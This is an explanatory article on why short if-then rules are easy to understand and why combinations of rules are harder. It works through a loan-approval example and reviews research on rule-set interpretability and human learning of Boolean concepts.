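# Interpretability of rule-based explanations: why short rules are easy to understand, and where that fails when rules are combined

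## What is a rule-based explanation, and what counts as understanding one?

A rule-based explanation uses sentences of the form "if these conditions hold, then this is the outcome" to describe how a model behaves, usually a model learned from data. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example: "if employed = no, then loan application = rejected". Researchers have produced such rules for credit, medical diagnosis, bail and school drop-out, and more recently for language models. Much of their appeal is that they read like ordinary instructions. A reader can follow a rule without knowing statistics and can check whether it applies to a particular borrower or patient.

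People who build rule-based models commonly assume that short rules are easy to understand and that a model made of short rules is too. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "rule" and "understand" mean, and each word is used in several senses.

### The parts of a rule model

Consider a lender that records six facts about each applicant, every one a plain yes or no: high income, no missed payments, high savings, two years in the current job, a guarantor, a small loan. The lender approves an application if at least one of these holds:

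- high income and no missed payments (the income rule);
- high savings and two years in the job (the savings rule);
- a guarantor and a small loan (the guarantor rule).

The lender refuses everyone else. Six yes/no facts combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, so the lender can distinguish only 64 kinds of applicant.

Each recorded fact is a feature. A condition, which logicians call a literal, is a test on one feature. Here the test is whether the answer is yes, but if the lender recorded income as a sum of money, a condition might be "income is above 40,000". Conditions joined by "and" make a conjunction, which is true only when all of them are true, so "high income and no missed payments" is false for a high earner who once missed a payment. A rule is a conjunction and the outcome it predicts, and it fires when all its conditions hold. Its length is the number of its conditions, which is two for each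 of the lender's rules.

Several rules for the same outcome, joined by "or", form a union of rules. The lender's approval policy is one. In logic this shape, an "or" of "ands", has the name disjunctive normal form, or DNF:

approve = (high income ∧ no missed payments) ∨ (high savings ∧ two years in job) ∨ (guarantor ∧ small loan)

Refusal has no rule of its own and is the default outcome when no rule applies. All the rules predict the positive outcome, and any case that no rule captures gets the other one, a design that *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) describes as customary where readability is the priority. The default is less simple than it looks, because it has an unwritten condition. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) gives this condition as the negation of all the other rules' conditions joined by "or". The lender therefore refuses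 only those applicants who fail all three of the income, savings and guarantor rules.

A rule set is an unordered collection of rules, which may predict different outcomes for the same case. The lender's original three rules cannot clash, since all of them approve. But suppose the lender adds a rule that refuses anyone with a missed payment and a large loan. An applicant who has both, but also has high savings and two years in the job, now matches one rule for approval and another for refusal. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, point out that a set with such clashes does not define a classification function, so someone has to add a way of breaking ties. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, report that their learned rule sets fell back on the tie-break or the default in 14 to 22 per cent of cases.

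A rule list resolves the clash between rules by putting them in order and using the first one that applies. An example is "if there is a missed payment and the loan is large, refuse; else if savings are high and the applicant has two years in the job, approve; else refuse." Each "else" adds an unwritten condition to what follows it, so the savings rule applies only to applicants the first rule has not refused.

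A decision tree arranges the conditions as branching questions. Each case follows one path from the top question to an end point, which gives the outcome, and a reader can write each path as a rule (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*). A tree for the lender might begin with income. A high earner with a missed payment would then face questions about savings and job, and the path to approval would be "high income, a missed payment, high savings, two years in the job". This path has four conditions, while the savings rule needs only two.

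Two quantities describe how a rule performs. Coverage is the share of cases in which it fires. The income rule covers 16 of the 64 possible applicants, because it fixes two features and leaves the other four free. (Among real applicants the share could be quite different, since high earners may also miss fewer payments.) *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) defines the coverage of a whole collection as

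coverage(S) = |⋃ cover(r)| / N,

where cover(r) is the set of cases in which rule r fires and N is the number of cases. A person who satisfies two rules counts once, so nobody can find the lender's coverage by adding up the three rules' shares.

A rule's precision is the share of the cases it covers for which its predicted outcome is right, which depends on what the prediction is compared with. Measured against the lender's own decisions, the income rule has a precision of 100 per cent by construction. It might do worse as a forecast of repayment. If it covers 200 past borrowers and 180 of them repaid, its precision is 90 per cent.

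### Three uses of rules

The same three-line set of rules can relate to what it explains in quite different ways. Guidotti and colleagues classify work in the field by this relation, which affects what a reader knows after understanding the rules.

Sometimes the rules are the whole model, and the lender's computer simply applies them. *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for learning such models from data, each consisting of a small number of short rules joined by "or". These rules cannot misdescribe the model, so if people misjudge it, they have misunderstood the rules.

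In other cases the model is a neural network or another opaque model, and the rules approximate it. Engineers fit the rules to the model's outputs and measure fidelity, the share of cases in which the two agree. Fidelity is separate from accuracy, since a faithful copy of a bad model repeats its mistakes. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) build compact rule sets of this kind, optimising for fidelity and readability among other goals. If the lender really used a network and the three rules matched it 90 per cent of the time, a person who understood the rules perfectly would still be wrong about the lender's decision in one case out of ten.

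A rule can also give the reason for a single decision. "High income and no missed payments, therefore approved" explains one applicant's approval and leaves out the savings route. Rorseth and colleagues define this kind of explanation strictly, as a conjunction of conditions such that every input that meets them leads the model to the same output, whatever the other features are. They apply it to language models that retrieve documents before answering. The conditions concern which documents the model received, and the method finds rules by running the model on different combinations of documents. In one of their examples, the rule is that the model ranks Oxford first whenever it receives a certain Times Higher Education article. Other methods require only that a rule hold with high confidence.

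These uses can coincide. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, observe that a rule set can serve as the global model while the single rule that fires for an example serves as the local explanation. This is convenient, but a reader can easily assume that the whole model is as clear as that one rule. The lender can also explain only approvals this way, because no rule fires for a refused applicant.

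### What it means to understand the rules

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluations of interpretability largely relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed tasks that an experimenter can score. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, adapted these tasks to rule sets about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, which no participant could already know about.

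In the most basic task, called forward simulation, the reader sees the rules and an applicant and predicts what the lender will do. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even if that output is factually wrong.

In a checking task, the reader also sees a decision and says whether it follows from the rules. In the lender example, the reader can confirm an approval by finding one rule that fires, but must check all three rules to confirm a refusal.

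A counterfactual task tests whether a reader can reason about changes to the input. Lage and colleagues altered one input and asked whether the answer would still be correct. For example, if an applicant satisfies both the income rule and the savings rule and their income then falls, the lender would still approve them under the savings rule. A reader who stopped at the income rule would get this wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim also had in mind a harder version, in which the reader must find a change that produces a desired output.

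Describing the whole model is a different task, because the reader has no particular applicant to work from and must state who gets a loan and who does not.

Finally, whether a person finds a rule plausible has little to do with whether they can use it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A model on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is very easy to apply, but nobody would believe it. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite rules about which cities offer a high quality of living. Users rated "host city of the Olympic Summer Games" highly as a reason, but gave low ratings to a rule about the number of records made and companies based in the city, though both are easy to check.

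A person can have some of these abilities without the others, even with a model as small as the lender's. A clerk who approves an application if it meets both conditions of any of the three rules, and otherwise refuses it, may rarely make a mistake after an afternoon's practice. But the clerk can process applications for years without noticing that every refused applicant lacks at least one condition from every rule. Asked what sort of person the lender refuses, the clerk might say "people without enough in their favour", which is wrong. An applicant with no missed payments, high savings and a guarantor, but a low income, a new job and a large loan, is refused because the three conditions they meet fall in three different rules. Someone with only a guarantor and a small loan meets fewer conditions but is approved, since both belong to the same rule. The clerk would still decide both cases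 correctly by checking the rules.

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec found such a gap in a study of 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. They showed each student either a rule set or a rule list, both learned from the same medical records. The students answered ten true/false questions about whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a diagnosis, and two questions that required a written description of the patients with a given disease.

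| | True/false questions right | Descriptions right |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | 97% | 81% |
| Rule list | 82% | 17% |

Readers can get half of the true/false questions right by guessing, so the columns are not directly comparable. But correcting for guessing only lowers the rule-list readers' score from 82 to about 64 per cent, which is still far above 17. The gap was much smaller for the rule-set readers. A common error among them was to describe only one rule when several led to the same disease, which is like summing up the lender as "it lends to people with good incomes and clean records". The participants were students who already understood the logical use of "and" and "or", so other readers might well do worse.

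Evidence on counterfactuals is more recent and harder to interpret. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a study of 340 online participants, some of whom received small decision trees that approximated a neural network. With the tree in view, they predicted the network's output correctly 78.7 per cent of the time on mushroom data and 74.8 per cent on wine data, where chance is 50. When they worked from memory, both figures dropped to 63.9. When asked to alter one feature of a wine so that the network changed its output, people who had learned the rules succeeded in only 26.8 per cent of attempts. Some may have read the rules correctly and still failed, because the network, not the tree, determined whether an attempt succeeded, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude from their modelling that the tree represented the network's thresholds for wine poorly.

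### Two claims

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the conventional wisdom in machine learning that people can interpret rule sets and other logical models more easily than the alternatives, and that the simpler the rule model, the better. This view combines two claims. The first is that a person can understand a short conjunction, such as "high income and no missed payments, so approve", and the second is that they can therefore understand a collection of them.

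Researchers seldom argue at length that a model made of readable rules is therefore understandable. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec come close when they reason that people can read a rule set and see how each rule works "one at a time". But they also accept that there is a cognitive limit on how complex the whole set can be, so they penalise large and overlapping sets. Guidotti and colleagues are more cautious, holding that rules cause some difficulty in understanding the whole model but have the advantage that a reader can study them individually. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that a model with fully visible workings must be easy to explain.

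The inference seems sound for predicting a single output, at least when there are few rules, because someone who can tell whether each rule fires can tell what the lender will do. It is much less secure for the other tasks. Which applicants the lender refuses, and whether someone would lose the loan if their income were lower, depend on all three rules together, so a reader can understand every rule and still not know the answer.

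## Why should a rule with few conditions be easy to understand?

Fürnkranz and colleagues complain that much work on explanation assumes that rules are interpretable without arguing for it. There is an argument, at least for a single short rule, and it is easiest to follow if we compare the rule with another kind of model.

Suppose the lender's income rule uses amounts instead of yes/no answers: approve if income is above 40,000 and there are no missed payments. The rival is a weighted sum of the same two features. An applicant gets one point for each 1,000 of income, loses 15 points for each missed payment, and needs more than 40 points for approval:

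score = income / 1,000 − 15 × missed payments

The two models agree about everyone with a clean record. They differ over people who have missed a payment, because under the score a high enough income makes up for it.

### Checking one applicant

Suppose an applicant has an income of 62,000 and one missed payment. To apply the rule, a reader compares each value with a fixed standard, one at a time. The income is above 40,000, so that condition holds. There is a missed payment, so the other condition fails. Neither answer depends on the other, and between checks the reader only has to remember that nothing has failed so far. Under the score, the reader can't tell whether an income of 62,000 is enough without knowing about the missed payments. The reader has to keep 62 in mind, subtract 15 for the missed payment and compare 47 with 40.

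Checking conditions separately helps a reader understand a rule only if the features mean something to that reader. *Natural Induction and Conceptual Clustering* (Michalski, Kaufman and colleagues, 2006) gives a rule that the program AQ21 learned from the gene activity of patients with a brain tumour. The rule predicts that the cancer is metastatic if Gene-1611 is at or below 100.9, Gene-1036 is between −41.76 and 160.8, and Gene-914 is at or below 121.5. Anyone who can compare numbers can apply this rule correctly, but only a reader who knows something about these genes could tell whether it is sensible.

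A single failed condition ends the check. The reader who finds a missed payment knows that the income rule does not fire, however high the income. This saves a good deal of work. If each condition holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others, the average number of checks for a rule with k conditions is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹ = 2 − (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹,

which is 1.5 for two conditions and still just under 2 for ten. So a long rule takes hardly more effort to reject than a short one. Only applicants who meet most of the conditions make a long rule slow to check.

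A reader of the score can sometimes stop early too. Someone with an income of 30,000 has 30 points before any deductions, and missed payments can only lower the total. But the reader has to notice that all the remaining weights are negative. If savings earned points as well, the reader could not stop at 30.

If all the conditions hold, the reader can also stop checking, because no other feature matters. An applicant with an income of 45,000 and a clean record gets the loan whatever their savings, job or guarantor. This is strictly true of the lender's rule, which is part of its policy, but rules learned from data often have exceptions. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, use the example "if the veil is white and the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous", with a precision of 90 per cent. One in ten of the mushrooms that fit this description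 is harmless, and a feature outside the rule may distinguish it from the others. The reader knows what the rule predicts for such a mushroom, but not everything relevant to whether it is poisonous. The gene rule had no exceptions in its training data, where it covered 16 of the 20 patients with metastatic tumours and none of the 26 others. With only 46 patients, this is weak evidence that it has no exceptions elsewhere.

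The same step assumes that the reader can interpret the rule alone, with no earlier rule in a list or conflicting rule in a set to override it.

### The shape of a rule

The people a rule covers also form a simple region. If income runs along one axis and missed payments along another, the income rule covers a strip that starts at 40,000 and stays at zero missed payments. More generally, when each condition limits one feature to a range, the covered cases are

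{x : aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every feature j in the rule},

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the ends of the range and either may be missing. (Whether the end points themselves count makes no difference to the shape.) This is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, and it extends without limit along every feature that the rule leaves out.

Michalski and colleagues draw such regions for their tumour data. They divide the activity of four genes into two, three, two and two ranges, which gives a diagram of 24 cells. The three-condition rule fills two cells, one for each range of the gene it omits. A one-condition rule about that gene fills twelve. Dropping conditions from a rule makes its region larger. Michalski and colleagues call the diagram easy to understand, but only for a few features with a few values each.

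A box is easy to understand because each side stays in the same place whatever the other features are. Under the rule, the lowest qualifying income is always just above 40,000. Under the score, it is just above 40,000 with a clean record, 55,000 with one missed payment and 70,000 with two. The score's boundary slopes, so the income requirement depends on the number of missed payments.

This contrast depends on the weights, however. Suppose the lender recorded only yes/no answers, gave one point for high income and one for a clean record, and approved applicants with two points. This weighted sum approves exactly the same applicants as the income rule. Weighted sums become harder to understand when strength on one feature can compensate for weakness on another.

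A reader can also state the rule in one sentence that describes a group of applicants, "people who earn more than 40,000 and have never missed a payment", provided they take "and" in its strict logical sense, which people do not always do. The score fits into one sentence too, "one point for each thousand of income, less fifteen for each missed payment", but this describes a calculation, and a listener must do some more work to find out who passes.

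### Where the argument comes from

Researchers linked rules to human thinking before most machine learning existed. *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, Sammut's history of programs that learn logical rules, starts with psychologists' research on how people learn concepts, which influenced early work in artificial intelligence. In 1983 Ryszard Michalski made the link a requirement in his comprehensibility postulate, which Craven quotes in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996). Under this postulate, a learning program should produce symbolic descriptions that resemble, in meaning and structure, those a human expert might give of the same things. The components should be "comprehensible as single 'chunks' of information, directly interpretable in natural language", and the descriptions should combine quantitative and qualitative concepts.

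In the wording Craven quotes, Michalski sets no maximum for the conditions in a conjunction or the conjunctions in a description, and he does not mention brevity. His demand for single "chunks" applies to the components, so a description with two hundred clear components could meet it. Only his looser demand, that the result resemble an expert's work, applies to the whole description, and some experts give long ones.

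Brevity later became the usual proxy for comprehensibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that Michalski considered the postulate "crucial" for rule learning, but that researchers have rarely done more than equate comprehensibility with simplicity. They quote Michael Pazzani's objection from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that affects comprehensibility.

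AQ21, the program Michalski's group used in 2006, first compares candidate descriptions by how well they fit the data, and considers simplicity only among those close to the best. By default, each "and" adds 4 to a description's complexity and each "or" adds 10, with smaller amounts for the comparisons inside each condition. The three-condition gene rule has a complexity of 17, the one-condition rule has a complexity of 5, and the "or" that joins them adds another 10. So the program's designers penalized adding a rule more than adding a condition. These values are program settings and do not measure how hard the rules are for people to read.

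Another reason to prefer rules and trees, according to Craven, is that a reader can see which features they use and how those features relate. He calls their ease of understanding a "purported" advantage, and argues that some models with numerical parameters can also be quite comprehensible when their parts correspond to known features of the problem. Many parts of a neural network correspond to nothing a person has a word for. The lender's score is much easier to read because both of its inputs have familiar names, so rules have a far smaller advantage over a short score like this than over a network.

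Donald Michie, another early machine learning researcher, offered a different account of why some programs suit people. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes his "human window" as the programs that strike the right balance between how much a person must store and how much they must compute. The lender could publish its whole policy as a table of all 64 kinds of applicant. Looking up an answer would take no calculation, but nobody would remember the table. A score with a weight for each feature is compact but requires arithmetic. A single short rule requires little memory or calculation. The same paper also makes a conjecture about how many possible rules a person can search through, in terms of the available concepts and the number of conditions per rule. That conjecture concerns people trying to discover a rule, which is harder than reading one.

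### How many conditions are few?

Most of the argument so far applies to a conjunction of any length. A reader can check twenty conditions one at a time, stop at the first failure and ignore every other feature, and the covered cases still form a box. The conditions should be few because human memory is limited, a claim people often support with a number from psychology.

The most famous number is seven, which George Miller popularised in 1956. Part of his evidence came from tasks in which people identified a stimulus, such as a tone of a certain pitch, from a set of possible ones. As the set grew, the information people transmitted through their answers increased at first, then levelled off at roughly the amount needed to tell seven alternatives apart. Miller also discussed how many items people can repeat back immediately, which is also about seven, but neither task involves applying a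 rule.

In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) argues for a lower limit of about four chunks on average. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as a unit. The limit appears only when people cannot rehearse the material or use long-term memory to build larger chunks, for instance because too much arrives at once. In a later experiment by Cowan and a colleague, people who had to keep repeating the word "the" remembered only about three chunks from a list, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair they had already learned.

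This makes it hard to convert a limit of four chunks into a limit of four conditions. To a new clerk, "income is above 40,000" may be three things to remember: the feature, the direction and the threshold. Two such conditions would exceed the four-chunk limit. An experienced loan officer may need less memory for the same conditions, remembering each as one chunk, or the whole income rule as "a standard good applicant".

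Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, studied something closer to reasoning by asking 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with this type of data, to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when extra income helps applicants with clean records more than applicants without. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference depends on a third variable, and each further variable adds another dependence of this kind. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems, and participants did no better than chance on five-way problems. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four variables together.

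A conjunction is an interaction in this sense, since extra income changes the outcome only if the other conditions hold. The researchers chose interactions because a person has to consider all the variables together and cannot easily split the problem into smaller ones. But a reader can split a five-condition rule into five small questions and answer them in turn, without thinking about five variables at once, so the result does not show that such a rule is too hard to understand. It is a better guide to harder tasks, such as working out from a set of past decisions how five features jointly affect the outcome.

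None of this research therefore sets a maximum length for a rule the reader can see, since extra conditions then mainly add reading time. The memory limits matter more when the rule is out of sight, as it often is for a clerk at a counter or a doctor on a ward. For example, Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants predicted a network's output less accurately once they could no longer see the decision tree.

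### One rule at a time

Kliegr and colleagues chose to study individual rules instead of whole models because a rule is "a small self-contained item of knowledge". Fürnkranz and colleagues say that the individual rules in a model are often easier to understand than the whole model. Both claims are plausible, but neither gives a reason to think that a person who understands each rule also understands all the rules together.

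Some of the steps clearly apply only to a single rule. One failed condition shows that the income rule does not apply, but it does not decide the application. Translating rules into a sentence also becomes less reliable when there is more than one. Michalski and colleagues put their two tumour rules into one English sentence, which lists the three gene conditions and then adds "or the expression of Gene-1783 is above the threshold T5". In the program's output, this last condition is enough by itself to predict metastatic cancer, but a reader could easily take it as an alternative to the Gene-914 condition alone, with the other two genes still required. The argument for short rules explains why a person can follow either of these rules, but not whether they can follow several rules together.

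## Are conjunctions easier to learn than other logical forms?

Combining rules means putting "or" between conjunctions, and psychologists have compared "and" with "or" since the 1950s. In most of their experiments, participants are not told the rule. They see an object, guess whether it belongs to a group, learn whether they were right, and repeat this until their guesses are reliably correct. If people learn "large and red" sooner than "large or red", this suggests that a single rule is easier to learn than even the smallest combination of rules.

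### "And" against "or"

*On the learning difficulty of visual and auditory modal concepts* (Vigo, Doan and colleagues, 2017) describes two classic studies. Neisser and Weene (1962) used strings of four consonants and told participants that two of the letters would matter. The researchers expected people to build harder concepts out of easier ones, in three levels, and the errors partly supported this. Bourne (1970) used geometric figures, named the two relevant attributes and left participants to find the logical connection between them. A participant passed after 16 correct answers in a row.

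Bourne tested four ways of joining two conditions, and participants made the fewest errors on "and", followed by "or", "if" and "if and only if". In the lender example, where the conditions are high income and a clean record, "and" covers people with both, and "or" covers people with at least one. "If high income, then clean record" covers everyone except high earners with a missed payment. "If and only if" covers people with both and people with neither.

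Children also find "and" easier than "or". Snow's *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Thinking in Children* tested five groups, aged from five to thirteen, on logically equivalent tasks. Every group made more errors with "or", and the gap stayed about the same across the ages.

Other researchers have failed to reproduce Bourne's order. In 1978, Reznick and colleagues found that "and" and "or" were both easier than the other two connections, but did not rank one above the other. Vigo and colleagues ran an experiment with 72 students, who learned which flasks an art collector liked or which tones a musician liked. The students knew the four properties that could vary, but not which two mattered, and had three seconds for each answer. Concepts that pick out one combination in four, as "and" does, took an average of 3.40 trials, where a trial is one pass through the four objects. Concepts that pick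 out three in four, as "or" does, took 3.70, but the difference was not reliable. "Both or neither" and "exactly one" took 7.09.

The advantage of "and" over "or" therefore seems to depend on how the experimenter runs the task. The difficulty of "both or neither" is much more consistent, even though that rule is also just a union of two short conjunctions.

### Six ways to divide eight cases

Two yes/no features allow very few concepts, so in 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used three, which give eight objects, and put four in the group and four outside it. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but only six types if we count choices as the same when they differ only by swapping features or swapping a feature's two values.

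Suppose the lender looked only at income, payment record and savings, and approved four of the eight kinds of applicant. It might use any of these policies:

- Type I: approve everyone with a high income.
- Type II: approve people who have both a high income and a clean record, or neither.
- Type III: judge people with a clean record by their income, and everyone else by their savings.
- Type IV: approve anyone with at least two of the three good points.
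- Type V: go by income, but reverse the decision for people with both a clean record and high savings.
- Type VI: approve anyone with an odd number of good points.

Shepard and colleagues found that type I was the easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), report that this order held across quite different methods. In one experiment, participants guessed and received feedback. In two others, they saw all eight objects already sorted and had to remember the grouping and state a rule for it. Other researchers have since replicated the order many times.

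The number of rules cannot explain this order. A lender could write any of the six policies as a list of the four approved kinds of applicant, each described by all three features. Every such list is a union of four rules with three conditions each, yet one is very easy to learn and another is very hard.

### The shortest formula

Some of the lists can be shortened more than others. Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), proposed that this difference makes some concepts easier to learn than others. A concept's Boolean complexity is the number of conditions in the shortest logically equivalent formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not", counting a condition each time it appears.

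Take a lender with these two rules, where a is high income and b is a clean record:

(a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b) = a ∧ (b ∨ ¬b) = a

The first rule approves high earners with a clean record and the second approves high earners without one. Everyone either has a clean record or doesn't, so the record is irrelevant and the policy's four conditions reduce to one, high income.

Now change the second rule so that it approves people with neither:

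(a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬b)

This union also has two rules of two conditions, but it can't be written with fewer conditions. A higher income helps an applicant with a clean record and harms an applicant without one. In a formula made of "and", "or" and "not", a feature that appears only once can move the outcome in only one direction, so income must appear at least twice. The same is true of the payment record, so the formula needs at least four conditions.

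The rule lengths add up to four for both unions, so the sum is a poor guide to how hard a union is to learn. The difficulty depends on how the rules fit together. The lender's real policy from earlier, with its income, savings and guarantor rules, is another union that cannot be shortened. Its outcome depends on all six facts and the formula mentions each once, so its Boolean complexity is six.

Feldman calculated lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for Shepard's six types, which matches their order of difficulty exactly. Six types are a small sample, so he tested 41, covering every type with three or four yes/no features and two, three or four objects in the smaller group. These types fall into six families, defined by the number of features and the size of the smaller group.

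The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Each of the 215 participants worked on one family. For each concept, the participant spent 10 to 20 seconds looking at a screen that showed every possible amoeba, with members of the "species" in the upper half and the rest below. The amoebas then reappeared one at a time in random order, and the participant said whether each belonged. Feldman also tested most types a second time with the labels swapped, so there were 76 concepts in all.

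Accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. Complexity and the choice of labels together explained about half of the variation in accuracy among the 76 concepts. Within single families, complexity explained 37 to 98 per cent of the variation, but some families contain only three or four types, and a straight line easily fits so few points. Feldman acknowledged that much remained unexplained, especially for concepts with four features.

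### Which group gets the name

Feldman called the choice of labels "parity". In the "Up" version of a concept, the species to learn was the smaller group, and in the "Down" version it was the larger group. Swapping the labels doesn't affect Boolean complexity, since it only puts a "not" in front of the formula. Participants still did better with the Up versions throughout.

Feldman proposed a new explanation for the advantage of "and". A lender that requires a high income and a clean record approves one of four kinds of applicant. A lender that requires only one of the two approves three kinds and refuses people with a low income and a missed payment, a group that is itself defined by a conjunction. Both rules separate one kind of applicant from the other three, and both have two conditions, so "and" and "or" are equally complex. On this account, people find "and" easier because the group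 it defines is the smaller one.

The older experiments do not fit this account neatly. "If high income, then clean record" has two conditions and covers three cases in four, just as "or" does, so the two should be equally hard. But Bourne's participants found the "if" rule harder, and so did Neisser and Weene's. Vigo and colleagues suggest that some features are easier to put into words than others, which may make one version of a concept easier than another with the same structure. Their results also fit Feldman's account poorly, because students learned the larger groups almost as quickly as the smaller ones. However, they gave feedback after every answer, while Feldman's participants studied a sorted display, and people may attend to the smaller group mainly when they can see both at once.

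Aitkin and Feldman (2006), in *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features*, used such a display with nine coloured shapes, split into groups of three and six or four and five. Parity made no significant difference, which they attribute to the groups being so close in size, but with only 14 participants they could easily have missed a small effect. The wording of the labels may also matter. Pertsova (2012), in *Linguistic categorization and complexity*, models a learner that reproduces the advantage of "and", as well as an effect of whether the second group has its own name or is labelled "not" the first.

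Designers of rule models face a similar choice when they decide which outcome the rules should describe and which should be the default. An applicant can fail each of the lender's three rules in three ways out of four, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 64 possible kinds of applicant fail them all and are refused. The rules approve the other 37, so they describe the larger group. Someone learning the policy from past decisions might do slightly better by concentrating on refusals, but the effect would probably be small because the two groups are close in size.

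### Were the formulas really the shortest?

Finding the shortest formula is computationally hard, and Feldman used approximate methods such as factoring. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, used a more systematic procedure and found shorter formulas for some of Shepard's types, most clearly Type III. Under Feldman's formula for that type, the lender approves people with a high income, unless they have both low savings and a missed payment, and also people with a low income, high savings and a missed payment. This formula uses six conditions, but the same policy can be written with four, as "high income and no missed payment, or high savings and a missed payment".

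Written as a union of rules, Type IV ("at least two of the three good points") needs three rules of two conditions each, or six conditions in total. The formula "a high income and either of the other two, or both of the others" needs only five, because it puts an "or" inside a conjunction. A rule set doesn't allow this nesting, so a concept's Boolean complexity can be lower than the number of conditions in any rule set for it.

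In *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, Vigo (2009) later counted nine of the 41 lengths as too high. Other researchers revised 148 of the 253 entries in Feldman's larger catalogue and ran new experiments in which participants sorted objects by rules that were longer than necessary.

The correct lengths for the six types are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. They still predict that type I is the easiest and type VI the hardest, but they also predict that type III is as easy as type II, and that three types people find about equally hard differ in difficulty. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird add that the corrected lengths predict Feldman's own data much less well. Even with the original lengths, Feldman explained 50 per cent of the variation, of which parity accounted for almost 20 percentage points and length for roughly 30. Feldman's data did not reproduce Shepard's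 exact order either.

There is decent evidence that more compressible concepts are easier for people to learn, but Feldman overstated the relationship by calling difficulty "directly proportional" to Boolean complexity.

### Other accounts of the difficulty

Vigo's alternative is to ask what happens to the members of a group when one feature changes. Under type I, approved applicants stay approved if their record or savings change, and all of them lose approval if their income changes. Under type VI, any single change reverses the decision. Vigo takes, for each feature, the share of members that stay in the group after the change, and combines these shares into a measure of invariance:

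structural complexity = size of group / (1 + √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²))

For type I the shares are 0, 1 and 1, so the complexity is 4 / (1 + √2), or about 1.66. For type VI the shares are all 0, so the complexity is 4. High invariance means a learner can ignore some features, at least for some cases.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird propose that people imagine each kind of possible member of a group as a mental model, and merge these models where they can. If patients with a fever and a rash have a certain disease whether or not they have a headache, a learner can drop the headache and remember one model instead of two. The number of models remaining predicts how hard the concept is. Each model is a conjunction and the models are alternatives, so counting them is close to counting the rules in a simplified union.

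| Type | Length used by Feldman | Correct length | Mental models | Structural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.66 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.14 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2.14 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2.34 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4.00 |

Structural complexity reproduces the observed order best. The number of mental models, like the corrected lengths, doesn't distinguish type II from type III. Over Feldman's 76 concepts, however, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the number of mental models explains 57 per cent of the variation in difficulty and structural complexity about 42 per cent. A second measure of Feldman's, which breaks a concept down into simpler regularities, explains about 50 per cent. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird are comparing their own theory with its rivals, but they accept that Feldman's second measure captures something theirs does not.

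In one of their experiments, 28 students worked out how three switches controlled a light and then explained it in their own words. Only 2 per cent of the descriptions were as short as logically possible. Most were lists of alternatives joined by "or", as the theory of mental models would suggest. But many also used ideas that are clumsy to express with "and", "or" and "not", such as two switches being "in the same position". The students found it easy to understand a light that comes on when the switches are "all on or all off", although all of these theories imply that it should be difficult.

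Kettner, Heinrich and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering of Boolean Concepts* (2022), went back to this experiment and tried to predict which problems each student would get right. Assuming that every student solved every problem was correct 82.5 per cent of the time. The best version of the mental-model theory reached 87.6 per cent and shortest formulas reached 84.5 per cent, but no theory was significantly better than the simple assumption. This was a weak test, because there were few problems and most answers were right. Still, theories that predict average difficulty have not yet been shown to predict what a particular person will find hard.

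Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008), offer a reason why length should matter at all. Their ideal learner considers many possible rules and weighs them by Bayes' theorem:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

The first term on the right is the learner's belief in the rule before seeing any examples, and it falls roughly exponentially with the number of symbols in the rule. The second term falls exponentially with the number of examples the rule gets wrong. A learner therefore needs more evidence to accept a long rule than a short one. The model fit people's judgements well in several well-known experiments and in a new one with seven features.

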